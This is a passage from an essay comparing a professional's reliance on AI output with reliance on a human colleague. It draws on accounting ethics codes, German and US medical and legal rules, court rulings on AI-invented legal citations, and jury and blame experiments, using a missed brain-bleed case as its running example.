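A better reply uses the standards that Sparrow and Flenady set for vouching. The radiology department can check whether the system works and the physician can't, so an inquiry is wrong to treat her as having vouched for it. *When Doctors and AI Interact* (Verdicchio and Perin, 2022) analyses human responsibility in terms of meaningful control and due diligence, which also helps to limit what an inquiry can fairly ask of her. She controlled which scan she sent and whether she asked for another opinion, but not how often the system misses small bleeds.

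Mishra also considers the objection that nobody can judge a doctor fairly without knowing how the system reached its output. Under current standards, a doctor who consults a colleague about a possible stroke may have to understand the colleague's reasoning, which she can't do with an opaque system. Mishra proposes judging her by a different standard, based on what she can know, such as the system's past performance on similar cases and its stated confidence. Other doctors could then say whether she gave the output reasonable weight. Mishra accepts that this works only if patients do at least as well when doctors follow the new standard.

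This would deal with most of the unfairness, but only if the hospital gives her the information. If it tells her only that the system is "highly accurate" and withholds the figures, she can't work out how far to trust a "no bleed" result for a patient who has collapsed. An inquiry should then ask the hospital why it withheld the figures before asking her why she trusted the output.

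## How do professional rules and courts treat the two kinds of reliance?

An inquiry into the missed bleed would judge the physician by her profession's rules and by what courts have decided in similar cases. Accountants, doctors, lawyers and company directors all have rules about relying on other people, and some now have rules about relying on machines. If a profession thought the two kinds of reliance were alike, we would expect its rules for them to match.

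### Accountants and their two lists

Accounting offers the most direct comparison because one ethics code covers both kinds of reliance. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) writes the code, and many national bodies base their own on it. Section 220 applies to accountants who prepare information for their employer, and section 320 to accountants in public practice, who work for clients.

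Suppose an accountant needs a value for a company's office building, and either a property valuer emails her a figure of £12 million or an AI valuation model returns the same figure. IESBA's *Technology-related Revisions to the Code* (2023) sets the same basic duty in both cases. Under section 220, she must use professional judgement to decide what steps to take, if any, before using the figure. Under section 320, she must determine whether using it is appropriate for the intended purpose. However, the factors she should consider are different for the valuer and the model.

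| Factor | Work of a person | Output of technology |
|---|---|---|
| Past performance | Reputation and expertise | Prior experience with the technology, and whether people generally accept its use for the purpose |
| Resources | Resources available to the person | Not listed |
| Outside standards | Whether professional and ethics standards apply to the person | Not listed |
| Testing | Not listed | Whether anyone has properly tested the technology for the purpose |
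| Explanation | Not listed | Whether the accountant, or an expert she can consult, can understand and explain the technology |
| Task | Not listed | What the technology will do, and how far the accountant will rely on it |
| Inputs | Not listed | Whether the data and related decisions are appropriate |
| Control | Not listed | Who oversees the design, updates and monitoring, and who may use the technology |

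Only past performance appears on both lists. The longer list for technology doesn't necessarily set a higher standard, because the accountant can infer several things from a valuer's membership of a professional body. A member in good standing has usually passed examinations, follows valuation standards and can face discipline for careless work. If no such body oversees the AI model, the accountant or her firm has to ask about testing, updates and controls separately.

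The factor about inputs could easily apply to people too. The accountant makes the same mistake whether she gives the wrong floor area to a valuer or to the model. But a valuer who visits the building will probably notice the error, while the model may base its valuation on the wrong figure.

In both cases, the accountant should also consider whether she is in a position to find out what she needs to know. A recent recruit whose firm tells her to use its model may have no way of learning how anyone tested it. This affects blame because the Code tests her conclusions by whether a reasonable and informed outsider would probably agree with them, given what she knew or could reasonably be expected to know at the time. That test is close to the foreseeability test that Mishra applies to doctors, and it is the same whether the £12 million came from a colleague or a model.

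### Experts from outside

The rules for relying on people will soon be much longer. IESBA's *Revisions to the Code Addressing Using the Work of an External Expert* (2025) added section 290 for accountants in organisations and section 390 for those in public practice. Both sections cover outside experts whom accountants or their firms engage, such as valuers, lawyers interpreting contracts and engineers estimating oil reserves. They take effect on 15 December 2026, but for audits section 390 applies only to periods beginning on or after that date, or to audits as at a specific date on or after it.

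The accountant will have to evaluate three things about the valuer:

- competence, including credentials, disciplinary record and experience of similar work
- capabilities, meaning whether the valuer has the time and resources to use that competence on this job
- objectivity, including conflicts of interest and fees that depend on the result

If she can't determine whether the valuer has all three, she must not use the valuation. Under this rule, she would be at fault for relying on a valuer whose competence she had no way of judging.

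The new sections also make explanation part of the rules on relying on human experts. One factor in judging an expert's competence is whether the expert can explain the work, including its inputs, assumptions and methods. The Code also lists a threat that arises when an accountant has too little expertise to understand and explain the expert's conclusions. The 2023 revisions had already listed a similar threat for technology. An email that contains only "£12 million" will therefore be harder to rely on, even if the valuer took great care.

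The Code still allows the accountant to rely on an unexplained opinion, provided she evaluates the threat and reduces it to an acceptable level. She can consult someone else who is qualified to assess the valuation, or ask a second valuer to redo it. A physician who doubts a "no bleed" finding has much the same options.

The largest remaining difference concerns objectivity. For an audit, the accountant must ask the valuer to disclose in writing any financial interests in the company, conflicts of interest and previous work for it. The technology factors do not specifically address the interests of whoever built the model. Yet a developer who sells mainly to property companies might have reason to prefer high valuations, and the accountant could not easily detect this from a single figure. The Code's general duty to consider whether a source is biased or self-interested would still apply,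 but the accountant would not have to request a written disclosure.

Software cannot qualify as an external expert, because the Code defines an expert as an individual and, where appropriate, that individual's organisation. The new sections also require the accountant to agree with the expert on the nature, scope and objectives of the work. By agreeing, a valuer takes on part of the job, as the neuroradiologist does when he accepts the physician's question. A software licence may set out in detail what the user can do with the model without anyone agreeing to value this building.

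The new sections also don't cover people who work under the accountant's direction, supervision and review, such as subcontractors, or general sources of information, such as mortality tables. The Code therefore distinguishes specialists from people the accountant supervises and from reference data, and it has separate rules for technology.

### How much must an accountant understand?

In July 2026, IESBA's staff published guidance on emerging technologies, including AI. The guidance is organised around characteristics that can threaten ethical conduct, such as opacity, dependence on data, speed and non-determinism (the same input can produce different outputs) (IESBA, 2026). Accountants remain responsible for their judgements and decisions, however automated the work. CCAB, a group of accountancy bodies in the UK and Ireland, similarly warns in its *Draft Statement to the Profession on Use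 of AI* (2026) that accountants "cannot abdicate responsibility" for what their AI tools produce.

Buttery (2026), head of ethics at the Scottish accountancy body ICAS, writes in *IESBA issues guidance on the ethical implications of emerging technologies* that accountants need to understand a technology well enough to evaluate whether using it is appropriate and whether they can rely on its outputs. In an earlier article, *IESBA issues snapshot on the ethical implications of using technology, including AI* (2026), Buttery is stricter and describes relying on "unclear or unexplained outputs" as unacceptable.

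The text of the Code doesn't go that far. Being able to explain the technology is one of eight factors, and access to an expert who can explain it is enough. The explanation has to cover the technology and its suitability for the purpose, which is different from explaining a particular output. An expert might be able to say what data the valuation model learned from, how close its past estimates came to sale prices and which buildings it handles badly, without knowing why it valued this one at £12 million. On that reading, an accountant could properly rely on an opaque system if the tests were good enough.

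IESBA's *Technology Working Group Final Phase 2 Report*, which preceded the 2023 revisions, had suggested asking more of accountants. It recommended that they reasonably understand the rationale for a machine-learning tool's decisions before relying on it, though they needn't be able to explain the tool themselves. The group thought explanation mattered more as the stakes rose. An opaque valuation model would probably fail this test, however accurate it was.

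So an accountant who relied on a well-tested opaque model could be blameless under the Code's wording but at fault under Buttery's summary of it. IESBA has not settled the question. In a June 2026 presentation inviting research, it listed six questions that it could not answer alone (IESBA, 2026). The first was what "sufficient understanding" requires and whether this varies with context and the degree of reliance. Buttery reports that IESBA has decided against further changes to the Code for now and has planned separate guidance on AI for late 2026.

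The rules for people and machines are closer on excessive deference. The 2023 revisions include a warning to accountants about automation bias, the tendency to favour a system's output even when human reasoning or contradictory information casts doubt on it. The new sections include a warning about feeling pressure to defer to an expert because of the expert's perceived authority. An accountant who notices that a similar building next door has just sold for £7 million, and still enters £12 million without asking anyone, makes the same mistake whether the £12 million figure came from a system or an expert.

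AI did not create the temptation to hand over responsibility either. People who spoke to the working group had seen accountants treat an outside technology consultant as a "silver bullet" and use the consultant to play down their own duty of oversight.

Some reliance is at fault whether or not the output was right. *Seven ways technology can challenge ethics*, from ICAEW, the accountancy institute for England and Wales, mentions a policy against unapproved software as one of IESBA's examples of a suitable control. An accountant who uses a model her firm has prohibited is like a physician who accepts a scan reading from whoever answers the phone in radiology, qualified or not.

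### Doctors and other specialties

Medicine has well-developed rules for relying on a colleague. Under the American Medical Association's ethics code, physicians should consult only people with the right knowledge, skills and licence. German courts have gone further by setting out when one doctor may assume that another has done the work properly.

Under the German principle of trust (*Vertrauensgrundsatz*), doctors from different specialties who treat the same patient may each rely on the others to do their part with proper care. They lose that protection if they notice, or should notice, a clear mistake or a reason to doubt a colleague's competence. The principle covers the physician and the neuroradiologist, so she doesn't have to check his reading, but she can't ignore a clear mistake such as his calling a male patient "her".

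German lawyers call this a horizontal division of labour, because neither specialist supervises the other. In a vertical division, such as that between a senior doctor and a trainee, the senior doctor has to choose, instruct and monitor the trainee, and can rely on the trainee only as far as this supervision justifies. The law therefore draws much the same distinction between a specialist and a junior as the headache case.

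A 1999 decision of Germany's Federal Court of Justice shows a limit on how far doctors in different specialties may rely on each other. During a child's squint operation, the anaesthetist supplied pure oxygen near the face while the eye surgeon used a hot instrument to stop bleeding. A fire started and the child suffered severe burns. Each doctor had used a method that was acceptable in their own field, but the combination was dangerous. The court held that the doctors had a duty to coordinate, and that neither could simply trust the other to avoid the danger.

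A similar gap could arise in the headache case. If this patient had waited twelve hours, well past the six-hour limit in the British guidelines, the neuroradiologist might correctly report no visible blood and assume that the physician would do further tests, while the physician assumed that his report made them unnecessary. An AI system's output would leave the same gap, and in either case the physician would be the one who knew when the headache began.

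The principle of trust doesn't transfer easily to a machine, because it depends on the colleague having a duty of care. For equipment, Germany's civil code instead has section 630h, which presumes that the provider made an error if a patient is injured by a general treatment risk that the provider could fully control. Courts have applied this rule to defective devices. The burden of proof then usually falls on the hospital or practice that agreed to treat the patient.

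An AI system that misses a bleed isn't obviously a controllable risk of this kind. If it misses one bleed in ten when working as designed, the hospital can control whether to use it but can't prevent a particular miss. A hospital that let the system run on the wrong type of scan would be in a weaker position. Even so, a patient can sometimes presume that whoever ran the equipment failed to take care, whereas a doctor may presume that a colleague was careful.

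### The American test for medical software

In the United States, a rule about software depends directly on whether the doctor can check the reasons. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device, and so from the FDA's oversight of devices. The current guidance, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dates from 29 January 2026 and explains the four criteria that such software has to meet:

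1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyse medical images, or certain signals and patterns.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them in deciding about a patient.

The bleed detector fails the first criterion because it analyses CT scans, and even an excellent explanation wouldn't change this. Software that turns an assay's signal into a potassium level fails for the same reason, so the FDA puts both in the same category, and the law treats them as instruments that a regulator oversees.

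The fourth criterion matters for software that works from other information. Suppose a program recommends a lumbar puncture based on the patient's age, symptoms and time of onset. If it shows the guideline and facts it used, the physician can check whether the recommendation follows. If it shows only "lumbar puncture recommended", she can't, and the program will probably count as a device.

Some of the information the FDA recommends providing describes the software in general. According to Frier Levitt, a US law firm, it includes the intended use, the patient population, the required inputs and a plain-language account of how the developers built and validated the algorithm. That account is more like the neuroradiologist's training and track record than his reasons for calling a line calcium. A physician could know all of this and still not know why the program recommended a puncture for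 this patient.

A physician also needs time to use the information. According to the National Law Review, the FDA will consider how urgent the decision is and how automated the software is when it applies the fourth criterion. This is sensible, because a detailed explanation is little help to a physician who has to decide before she can read it.

The neuroradiologist's phone call would fail the fourth criterion, since "no bleed" gives the physician nothing to review. But the criteria determine whether software is regulated as a device, not whether a doctor was negligent, so they don't show that American law is stricter about relying on machines. An opaque program can still reach hospitals as a regulated device.

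The arrangement is fairly similar to the one for specialists. A physician can act on a neuroradiologist's unexplained opinion partly because a licensing board has assessed him, and a regulator can assess an opaque program before she uses it. If the software is exempt from that oversight because doctors are supposed to review its reasoning, the physician's review becomes the main safeguard. If she follows its recommendation without looking at the basis, she skips the check that justified leaving the software unregulated. The corresponding mistake with a cleared device is to use it for something its clearance doesn't cover.

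### Lawyers and invented cases

The best-known rulings about relying on AI concern lawyers, mostly for citing court cases that language models invented. Several of these rulings let us compare the two kinds of reliance directly, because one lawyer relied on the AI and others relied on that lawyer.

American courts were strict about relying on colleagues long before this. In *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989), the Supreme Court held that a lawyer who signs a court filing has a "personal, nondelegable responsibility" under the federal rules to make sure the filing has a proper basis, and can't leave this to a trusted partner.

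A federal court in Alabama applied similarly strict standards to AI in *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025). A lawyer for the former head of the state's prison system used ChatGPT to add citations to two motions, and the citations were false. Two colleagues whose names appeared on the motions had not checked what he added. The judge publicly reprimanded all three, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. She did not sanction two other lawyers on the team or the firm, which had taken steps to prevent such misuse.

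The person who trusted ChatGPT and the people who trusted him therefore received the same main penalties. Another federal judge penalized the AI user more heavily in *Wadsworth v. Walmart* (2025), in which eight of nine cases cited in a filing didn't exist. The lawyer who had used his firm's AI tool paid $3,000 and lost his permission to appear in the case. Two colleagues who had let their signatures be added to the filing without reading it paid $1,000 each.

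The first lawyer also wrote the document and put the false cases in it, so he would probably have faced the larger fine even if he had copied them from an unreliable website. The difference in fines is therefore weak evidence that trusting a colleague is more forgivable than trusting a machine. The colleagues were still fined for relying on a person.

The English High Court considered *Ayinde* and *Al-Haroun* together in 2025. In *Ayinde*, a barrister had cited five cases that didn't exist. In *Al-Haroun*, a solicitor had relied on legal research by his client, who had used AI tools. Of the 45 cases cited, 18 were fictitious. The court thought it extraordinary that a lawyer would depend on a client for the accuracy of legal research.

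The court said lawyers have the same duty to check AI output whether they use AI themselves or rely on someone else who has. It compared this to the duty of a lawyer who relies on a trainee solicitor, a pupil barrister or an internet search. Lawyers must therefore check AI output as they would a junior's work, even when a client or colleague passes it on.

The court judged the barrister more harshly than the solicitor. It found enough evidence to start contempt proceedings against her, though it chose not to, and found that the solicitor's conduct fell short of that threshold. It referred both to their regulators. The difference was mainly about honesty. The barrister denied using AI, and the court thought that either she had included false cases deliberately or her denial was untrue. The solicitor had not known that the cases were false.

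English law allows lawyers to defer to specialists. In *Ridehalgh v Horsefield* (1994), the Court of Appeal said that a solicitor who consults a barrister must still think about the advice, but that the more specialised the advice is, the more reasonable it will usually be to accept it. The court in *Ayinde* compared AI to a trainee rather than a specialist. The comparison was natural because anyone with access to a law database can check in a minute whether a case exists.

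These rulings are therefore weak evidence about opaque systems generally. Anyone can check a citation by looking it up, just as anyone can look in the daughter's room in Robbins's example, but the physician can't check as easily whether the patient has a bleed. A closer legal parallel to the physician's case would be an AI system's prediction that a claim will settle for £200,000, which the lawyer can't look up in a database.

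The American Bar Association comes closer to such cases in Formal Opinion 512 (2024), its main ethics opinion on generative AI. The opinion draws partly on the rules about supervising other lawyers and non-lawyers. In 2012 the association changed the title of the rule on non-lawyers from "nonlawyer assistants" to "nonlawyer assistance", which fits outside services and software more easily. Under the opinion, lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what a tool can and can't do, and how much they need to check depends on the tool and the task.

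In one of its examples, a lawyer uses AI to summarise many long contracts. If she has checked the tool's summaries against a smaller set of contracts and found them accurate, she needn't read every remaining contract herself. A supervisor might do the same with a new assistant, checking everything at first and less later.

The size of that first sample matters a great deal. Suppose the lawyer checks 50 randomly chosen summaries and finds no mistakes. If the tool were wrong 6% of the time, she would still have about a 5% chance of seeing no mistakes (0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 0.045). So her test can't comfortably rule out an error rate that would produce about 60 bad summaries in 1,000. This may be good enough for sorting routine leases, but hardly for finding the one clause that would cancel a merger. The opinion leaves how much to test to her professional judgement, and she could be to blame for testing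 too little.

### Directors and expert advice

Company directors have some of the strongest protection for relying on other people. Section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation law, which governs many large American companies, fully protects directors who rely in good faith on information from the company's officers and employees. It also protects their reliance on outside advisers if the directors reasonably believe the matter is within the adviser's professional or expert competence and the adviser was chosen with reasonable care on the company's behalf.

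Directors don't have to understand the adviser's reasoning in full. In *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), which arose from a very large severance payment at Disney, the Delaware Supreme Court said that shareholders could overcome the protection by showing, for example, that the directors didn't rely on the expert, had no good reason to think the advice was within the expert's competence, or were responsible for the expert being carelessly chosen. Shareholders could also show that the board had missed something so obvious that it was grossly negligent whatever the expert said. These faults closely resemble those the physician can commit in relying on the neuroradiologist.

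The statute protects directors who rely on what a "person" presents. Its wording doesn't cover a director who asks a chatbot about a merger and votes according to the answer, though he might have other defences. But if the finance director runs an AI valuation and presents the result to the board, the directors are relying on an officer of the company. The protection could then apply if they act in good faith and have no reason to doubt the officer or the method.

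The law can therefore treat the same output differently depending on whether a responsible person presents it to the board. This fits Sparrow and Flenady's idea of vouching fairly well. It also gives companies more reason to find someone who will present the output than someone who has tested it. A finance director who merely reads the chatbot's answer aloud adds no evidence that it is correct.

### Machines as witnesses

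A proposed American rule would apply the standards for human experts to machines. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, an expert may testify only if the expertise will help the court, the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data, and the expert has used reliable methods and applied them reliably to the case. The expert also has to answer questions. If one side offers a machine's output without an expert, nobody has to defend the method in the same way.

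Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would extend Rule 702's standards for expert testimony to machine-generated evidence offered without an expert, whenever those standards would apply to the same evidence from a human witness. To use an AI system's reading of a patient's scan this way, a party would have to show that the system's method was reliable and that it worked reliably on that scan. The rule would exempt the output of simple scientific instruments, such as thermometers.

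The federal judiciary's rules committee published the proposal in August 2025 and took comments until February 2026. Even if it passes every remaining stage, it can't take effect before December 2027. The proposal would make a machine's evidence no easier to admit than a specialist's, but it would allow that evidence even though the machine can't explain its output under questioning.

### Specialist, junior or instrument?

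The regimes don't agree on what an AI system most resembles.

| Regime | Relying on a person | Relying on a machine |
|---|---|---|
| IESBA's code | Specialist, whom the accountant must evaluate | Instrument, which someone must test and be able to explain |
| German medical law | Specialist across fields, junior within a hierarchy | Instrument |
| US medical software rules | Not covered | Instrument if it analyses images; other software escapes device rules only if doctors can review its reasons |
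| Court filings by lawyers | Junior, even if the colleague is senior | Junior |
| American Bar Association | Junior | Junior, with less checking after successful tests |
| Delaware corporation law | Specialist | No direct rule; directors can rely on the person who presents the output |
| Proposed Rule 707 | Specialist | Specialist, except for simple instruments |

Much of the variation depends on how easily the professional can check the answer. When checking is easy, relying on a colleague is no better an excuse than relying on a machine. Courts expect lawyers to check citations from anybody, because it takes a minute and needs no skill that a lawyer lacks. Directors can't easily redo a merger valuation, and a physician can't read a difficult scan as well as a neuroradiologist, so the rules for them focus on how they choose the source.

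When a physician can't check the advice herself, the rules let her presume a good deal about a specialist from the specialist's licence and professional duties. For a machine, the rules rely on testing and approval, which are seldom her job. If the people responsible for the testing and approval didn't do it, and she had no way of knowing, the rules give an inquiry little support for blaming her.

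## Do professionals and the public judge the two kinds of reliance alike?

A jury applying the rules may have to decide whether the physician acted reasonably, and her colleagues will form their own opinions whatever the verdict. Some experiments test whether professionals follow advice differently when they think it comes from AI, and others test whether onlookers blame a professional differently for following AI advice. The two kinds of experiment can give different results, because physicians might follow a machine as readily as a colleague and still think badly of another physician who did the same.

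### The same advice with two labels

In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues studied 138 radiologists and 127 physicians from internal and emergency medicine in the US and Canada. Each participant looked at eight chest X-rays, each with a short case history and a suggested diagnosis. Human experts had prepared all the suggestions, but some participants read that they came from an AI system called CHEST-AI, and the rest that they came from Dr. S. Johnson, an experienced radiologist. Both sources were described as performing on par with experts. Six of the eight suggestions were right and two were wrong.

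Radiologists rated the advice about half a point higher on a seven-point scale when they thought it came from Dr. Johnson rather than a machine. The other physicians showed no clear preference. The label made no significant difference to either group's final diagnoses, so the radiologists followed the machine's advice about as often even though they rated it lower. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 40 percentage points among radiologists and 38 among the other physicians.

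Gaube and colleagues describe physicians as "susceptible" if they never rejected wrong advice, which was true of 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the others. Each physician saw only two wrong suggestions, so these figures need not mean that a minority was especially gullible. Radiologists accepted about half of the wrong suggestions overall. If each of them had decided by tossing a coin, about 25% would have accepted both, 50% one and 25% neither. The actual figures were 28%, 44% and 28%. They fit fairly well with the simpler explanation that almost any radiologist would accept wrong advice on these X-rays about half the time. A radiologist who condemned a colleague for accepting one of these suggestions might easily have accepted it too.

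In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) used the same X-rays and labels with 223 physicians, but gave them only correct advice. This time neither group rated the AI's advice significantly differently from Dr. Johnson's, and radiologists were slightly more confident in their diagnoses when they thought the advice came from an AI. Across the whole sample, physicians also accepted the advice somewhat more often when it was labelled as coming from an AI, though the difference wasn't significant in either group alone.

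The change in ratings may be a reaction to the AI's mistakes. Correct AI advice without markings on the image scored 4.96 in the first experiment, where physicians also saw wrong advice, and 5.28 in the second. The same advice from Dr. Johnson scored 5.28 and 5.26. Seeing some wrong advice seems to have lowered physicians' ratings of the correct advice only if they thought all the advice came from an AI, although the two experiments tested different people about two years apart.

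These results date from before most doctors had much experience with language models. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023) describes a later test in which intensive-care doctors chose drug doses after seeing either an AI's suggestion or the doses that other doctors had prescribed. Only the AI's suggestions shifted their choices significantly. This doesn't show that doctors prefer AI advice, because a set of past prescriptions is weaker advice than a colleague's opinion about the current patient.

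None of this research suggests that a physician who follows an AI system is behaving unusually. If her colleagues think she was more reckless than one who followed Dr. Johnson's opinion, they are holding her to a standard that physicians in these experiments didn't meet.

### Jurors and the missed bleed

Most of the experiments on blame use mock jurors, who are members of the public reading about an imaginary lawsuit. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes one such experiment with more than 1,300 participants. In one of its two cases, a radiologist misses bleeding in a stroke patient's brain and is sued. The researchers varied what the jurors learned about AI.

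| What the jurors read | Share who sided against the radiologist |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | Just over 56% |
| AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| AI missed it too, and how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

A radiologist who overlooked a bleed that the AI had found was judged much more harshly than one who had no AI. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, thinks people may come to believe that AI is "magic" and never errs. He also thinks they sympathise more with a radiologist who contradicts the AI once they know its error rates.

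That is a plausible account of the cases where the radiologist and the AI disagreed. It doesn't explain why the error rate also helped a radiologist who had agreed with the AI, cutting the share of hostile jurors from half to a third. Perhaps those jurors reasoned that if a system's negative results are seldom wrong, a bleed it missed must have been very hard to see. That would be a sensible inference, and jurors could also make it about a human second reader with a good record.

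However, the experiment had no human second reader. Jurors might have been at least as harsh if the radiologist had overruled a colleague who spotted the bleed. The penalty could therefore be for contradicting anyone who turns out to be right, rather than for contradicting AI in particular.

The same research group then tested whether the radiologist's workflow mattered, with 282 new participants acting as jurors. In both versions of the case, the AI correctly flagged a brain scan as abnormal, the radiologist concluded that there was no bleeding, and the patient received t-PA, a drug that worsened the bleed and caused irreversible brain damage. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, he read it first without the AI and then again with it. According to *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*,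 106 of 142 jurors (75%) sided with the patient when the radiologist read the scan once, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) when he read it twice.

Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, which covers the study's publication in *Nature Health* in March 2026, notes that the researchers didn't explore the reasons. Jurors might have given the second radiologist credit for looking twice or for forming an opinion before the AI could influence him. A third version, in which he looked twice but only after seeing the AI's result, would help separate these explanations.

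Both would be reasonable grounds, since an extra look is extra care and a reading made without the AI is a better check on it. But in both versions the radiologist rejected a correct warning and, as far as the jurors knew, asked nobody else. Under Kempt and Nagel's rule of disagreement, that was his main fault. Reading the scan twice didn't correct it, so a drop of 22 percentage points seems too large.

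Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, worries that such verdicts will give radiologists an incentive to agree with the AI, because contradicting it looks risky. Patients would then go through follow-up scans and tests they don't need.

### Does following the AI protect a doctor?

The radiologists in those cases ignored a correct warning, whereas the physician in the headache case followed a mistaken all-clear. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an earlier experiment on both accepting and rejecting AI advice. In March 2020, about 2,000 American adults read a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommends either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or a dose five times as large. Her doctor accepts the recommendation or gives the other dose, and the treatment harms her. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether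 a reasonable physician could have made that decision.

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with new American participants, German adults and 248 German physicians. The table groups the average ratings by the dose the doctor gave. Higher ratings mean participants found the decision more reasonable.

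| Participants | Standard dose, AI recommended it | Standard dose, AI advised against it | Larger dose, AI recommended it | Larger dose, AI advised against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US public, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US public, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German public | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

In the 2020 results, the AI's support added 1.22 points whichever dose the doctor gave, while giving the standard dose added only 0.68. So the American public thought better of a doctor who gave an unusual dose on the AI's advice than of one who gave the standard dose against it. Legal scholars had feared the opposite, because negligence law traditionally favours standard care.

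Tacconelli and colleagues regard their American results as a replication, and the order of the four ratings is the same. But the AI's support improved the rating by only 0.42 points, about a third as much as in the earlier study. The public may have become less impressed by AI, or the two samples may have differed in some other way. Even the newer figures are about three years old.

The German physicians, who played the part of court-appointed experts, were more lenient than either the American or the German public. They rated the doctor's decisions 0.67 points higher on average than the American public did. The German public was the strictest group, so nationality doesn't explain the difference. Physicians may be more lenient because they know how hard such decisions are, or because they want to protect a fellow physician. According to *From Assistance to Autonomy*, surveys also find that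 the public mostly holds physicians responsible for harm in AI-assisted care, while physicians more often blame developers and institutions.

Again, there is no comparison with a human adviser. A hospital pharmacist's recommendation of the larger dose might have helped the doctor as much as the AI's did, or more.

### Blaming someone who followed a person

Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, compared how people punish selfish behavior after AI advice and after human advice. Decision-makers chose between keeping 100 points, worth £4, and keeping 60 while a charity received 40. Some first read advice for one option or the other, written by either another person or the language model GPT-4. Then 633 Americans judged the choices and could spend up to 20 of their own points on punishing a decision-maker, who lost three points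 for each point spent.

For a selfish choice made without advice, they spent an average of 5.41 points. If the decision-maker had followed advice to be selfish, they spent 4.35 when a person had written it and 4.33 when GPT-4 had. If the decision-maker had ignored advice to be generous, they spent 6.21 when it came from a person and 6.03 when it came from GPT-4. The source made no significant difference in either case. The sample was large enough to show that any true difference after selfish advice was probably smaller than about a third of a point.

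The evaluators also divided responsibility on a scale from 0 (the decision-maker was fully responsible) to 100 (the adviser was). When someone had followed selfish advice, the average was 37.8 for a human adviser and 35.7 for the AI. The evaluators therefore thought a person who followed AI was slightly more responsible than one who followed a human, but they didn't pay to punish that person more. Leib and colleagues suggest that the difference may have been too small to be worth paying for. On this scale, any responsibility not assigned to the adviser automatically goes to the decision-maker. Leib and colleagues point out that the scale may therefore have led people to treat responsibility as a fixed total, which is the mistake Zimmerman warned against.

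Selfish advice also excuses people in a different way from a false "no bleed". Someone who keeps the charity's money knows what she is doing and is only encouraged by the advice, whereas the false advice is why the physician doesn't know about the bleed. Leib and colleagues' result therefore provides little evidence about the epistemic condition, on which most of the physician's case depends.

Olvera, Kipp and colleagues (2020) found that jurors judged auditors more negligent if AI, rather than human members of the audit team, had chosen which anomalies to follow up. But AI helped the audit firm in two experiments described in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the effect of independence conflicts*, where appearing too close to its client affected jurors' judgements of the firm's liability less if AI had done the work. Jurors may reason that software has no personal ties to the client. If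 so, they are responding to a reason for doubting the source, as Goldman would want them to, although the software's developer might have its own interests.

In *Why Do Patients Derogate Physicians Who Use a Computer-Based Diagnostic Support System?*, Shaffer, Probst and colleagues (2013) asked whether people object to computer advice in particular or to a doctor's needing advice at all, and found that they objected to the computer. Participants thought doctors who used one were less capable than doctors who consulted a colleague, according to HealthExec's *Patients view docs using CDS tools as less capable*. Yet The Hospitalist reports that they were also less likely to hold the computer's users responsible for bad outcomes. People can evidently think less of a doctor's ability without being more ready to blame her, so a survey about trust or competence can't be used to measure blame. Opinions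 of ability may also have changed, since *How the UK public views the use of diagnostic decision aids* notes that more recent research has found people appreciating professionals who use such aids.

People may also treat AI as more than a tool without noticing. In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023) asked people about drivers whose cars had a warning system, either with or without AI. Participants regarded both kinds as mere tools, yet they divided responsibility between the driver and the system only when it used AI. They also gave the AI more credit when the driver avoided an accident than blame when the driver crashed.

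Ordinary people seem willing to give some of the blame to the machine, which is a difficulty for the view that a physician must carry all of it because her adviser can't carry any. They may be wrong to do so. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* reports that people blame an AI more if they see it as having a mind, which suggests one source of error. Even so, an inquiry that expects the public to put all the blame on the physician may be mistaken.

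### The experiment that is missing

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have compared how much people blame a professional for an honest mistake after AI advice and for the same mistake after a colleague's advice. Such an experiment wouldn't be hard to run. Participants would read about the physician and the headache patient, with "no bleed" randomly attributed to either a neuroradiologist or an AI system. Everything else would be the same, including the adviser's stated miss rate, the hospital's permission to act on the verdict and the physician's lack of reasons for it.

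The design would need more versions to show why any difference arose. In one, the neuroradiologist would die an hour after the call. If people blamed the physician more for following the AI than for following a living colleague, but the colleague's death didn't increase the blame, then the AI's inability to answer for its mistake couldn't be the whole explanation. In another, the adviser would refer to a male patient as "her", to test whether people expect the physician to notice a warning sign equally whether the advice comes from an AI or a colleague. In every version, half the participants should read that the patient was fine, so that the researchers can separate people's judgments of the decision from their judgments of the outcome.

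After reading the story, participants should say separately whether the decision was reasonable, how much blame the physician, the adviser and the hospital each deserve, and who owes the family an explanation. Their answers should not have to add up to 100. The researchers should also ask how accurate participants think the adviser was, because someone who reads that the AI misses one bleed in 20 may assume that it misses more. That person has a good reason to judge more harshly, but without the accuracy question, her answer would look like prejudice against machines.

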